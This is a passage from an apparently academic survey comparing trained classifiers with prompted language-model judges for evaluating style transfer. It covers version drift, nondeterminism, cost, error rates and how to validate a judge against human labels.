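The company behind a hosted language model can update or withdraw it, and a new version may be much stricter, whereas anyone with a copy of a classifier can run it again years later and get the same verdicts. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had two versions of Claude Opus review the same 24 research papers and told both that about 30% of submissions are accepted. Opus 4.6 accepted 92% and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. Changes to the prompt and the surrounding software moved each version's acceptance rate by at most 25 percentage points, while the gap between versions stayed between 43 and 79 points.

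Yang, Hou and Yang found much less change between successive MiniMax models. When these models judged which of two answers was better, their accuracy differed by at most 2.2 points from one release to the next. One likely reason is that a judge can choose between two answers without a standard for what is good enough. Style accuracy relies on yes-or-no verdicts, which require such a standard, so it is more affected by changes in the judge's strictness.

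Even the same version can give different replies to the same prompt. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini produced distinct outputs in about 24% of repeated runs at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness, and Llama-3.1 8B in about 9%. Those outputs were longer texts, and a reply of 0 or 1 should vary less. Evaluators can measure the variation by running a few hundred outputs through the judge twice.

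Asking the same model several times and taking the majority vote reduces this variation but not the judge's systematic errors. For the smallest judge that Yang, Hou and Yang tested, accuracy on one difficult dataset rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five, because the model repeated nearly all its mistakes from vote to vote. Combining different models works better in some settings. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that averaging the ratings of three models reduced the average deviation from human ratings by 35% to 37%.

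### Choosing between a classifier and a prompted judge

The best argument for replacing classifiers is that strong prompted models have agreed with people much more than classifiers have on the same style transfer outputs. Their performance also seems to drop less on machine-written text. In tests by Jangra and colleagues, the performance of language model judges fell by 11.3% from the easiest test to the one with model-written texts, compared with 38.3% for style embeddings.

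Prompted judges cost less than human annotators but more than small classifiers. Yang, Hu and colleagues paid $77.81 to have two models score 2,000 answers, and estimated that human annotation would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. At the models' rate, scoring ten systems on 1,000 sentences each would cost about $390. But a developer who uses the judge as a reward in training might need a million scores. Those would cost about $39,000, while a small classifier could produce them for almost nothing.

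Classifiers also make results easier to reproduce than models available only through a company's service, because researchers can store a classifier and keep it unchanged. They can do the same with a prompted model if its weights are downloadable. The open models in older style transfer tests were poor judges, but several of the newer models that Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested also have downloadable weights, and no single model was best in their experiments.

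Classifiers may still be better for narrow styles that are hard to describe in a prompt. An evaluator can explain "polite" in a sentence, but not everything that distinguishes Proust from Yourcenar. *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* identifies authors with a simple linear classifier that uses counts of three- to five-character sequences. The classifier was almost always right on the novelists' own prose, but its accuracy on imitations is unknown. The paper did not test a prompted judge on the same texts, so the classifier's advantage is plausible but unproven.

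Training a language model on human judgments combines the two approaches. Protasov and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1 8B on ratings of outputs from 14 detoxification systems and tested it on outputs from six others. In five of the nine languages, it agreed with people better than any of the larger prompted models did. Mukherjee and colleagues had found a model of the same size nearly useless when they only prompted it. The data and languages differ, but the contrast suggests that a small model can become a good judge if it learns from ratings of real outputs. This takes many ratings, and Protasov and colleagues probably used more than 11,000 rated outputs for training.

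For a common style in a widely spoken language, a strong prompted model is now the better default for a final evaluation. A classifier remains useful for quick checks during development, for rewards during training, and for styles with plenty of labelled text but no clear description. Using both also helps when a system was trained against a classifier, because a prompted judge is less likely to share that classifier's mistakes.

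### Measuring the prompted judge's errors

Like any other judge, a prompted language model has a sensitivity and a specificity, and the two can be very unequal. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested language models as judges of feedback on students' programs and found that they accepted more than 96% of valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of invalid feedback. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25 would give a system with a true success rate of 60% a score of about 88%, and one with a true rate of 80% a score of about 92%. The paper used a small set of human labels to correct for the judges' bias, which reduced the largest error in the estimated success rates to 1.2%.

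Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis that found that fewer than 8% of papers using a language model to judge generated text explicitly validated it against human ratings. A high correlation with human ratings in another paper is a weak substitute, because the correlation depends on the task, the language and, as Narayanan found, the panel of raters.

The validation protocol for classifiers also works for prompted judges, but the evaluator should choose the prompt on one set of labelled outputs and measure the error rates on another. Trying twenty prompts and reporting the agreement of the best one on the same labels would make the judge look better than it is. The evaluator should also record the exact model version, the full prompt, the settings and the raw replies, and say how the program handled replies without a clear verdict. If it dropped them, the score would cover only the outputs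 that were easy to judge.

Researchers can use the same human labels to compare a classifier with a prompted judge. In the earlier example with 200 labelled outputs, the classifier accepted 133 of the 140 good ones and 18 of the 60 failures. Suppose a prompted judge accepts the same number of good outputs but only 9 of the failures. Its Youden's J is 0.80, compared with 0.65 for the classifier. If each judge also scores 1,000 unlabelled outputs, prediction-powered inference gives a 95% interval of ±4.3 points with the prompted judge and ±4.9 with the classifier. Collecting more labels may narrow the interval more than switching to the better judge does.

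When a new version of the judge appears, the evaluator can reuse the existing human labels as long as the outputs they describe haven't changed. The evaluator runs the new version on the labelled sample to get its error rates, and on every system's outputs to get scores that can be compared with one another.
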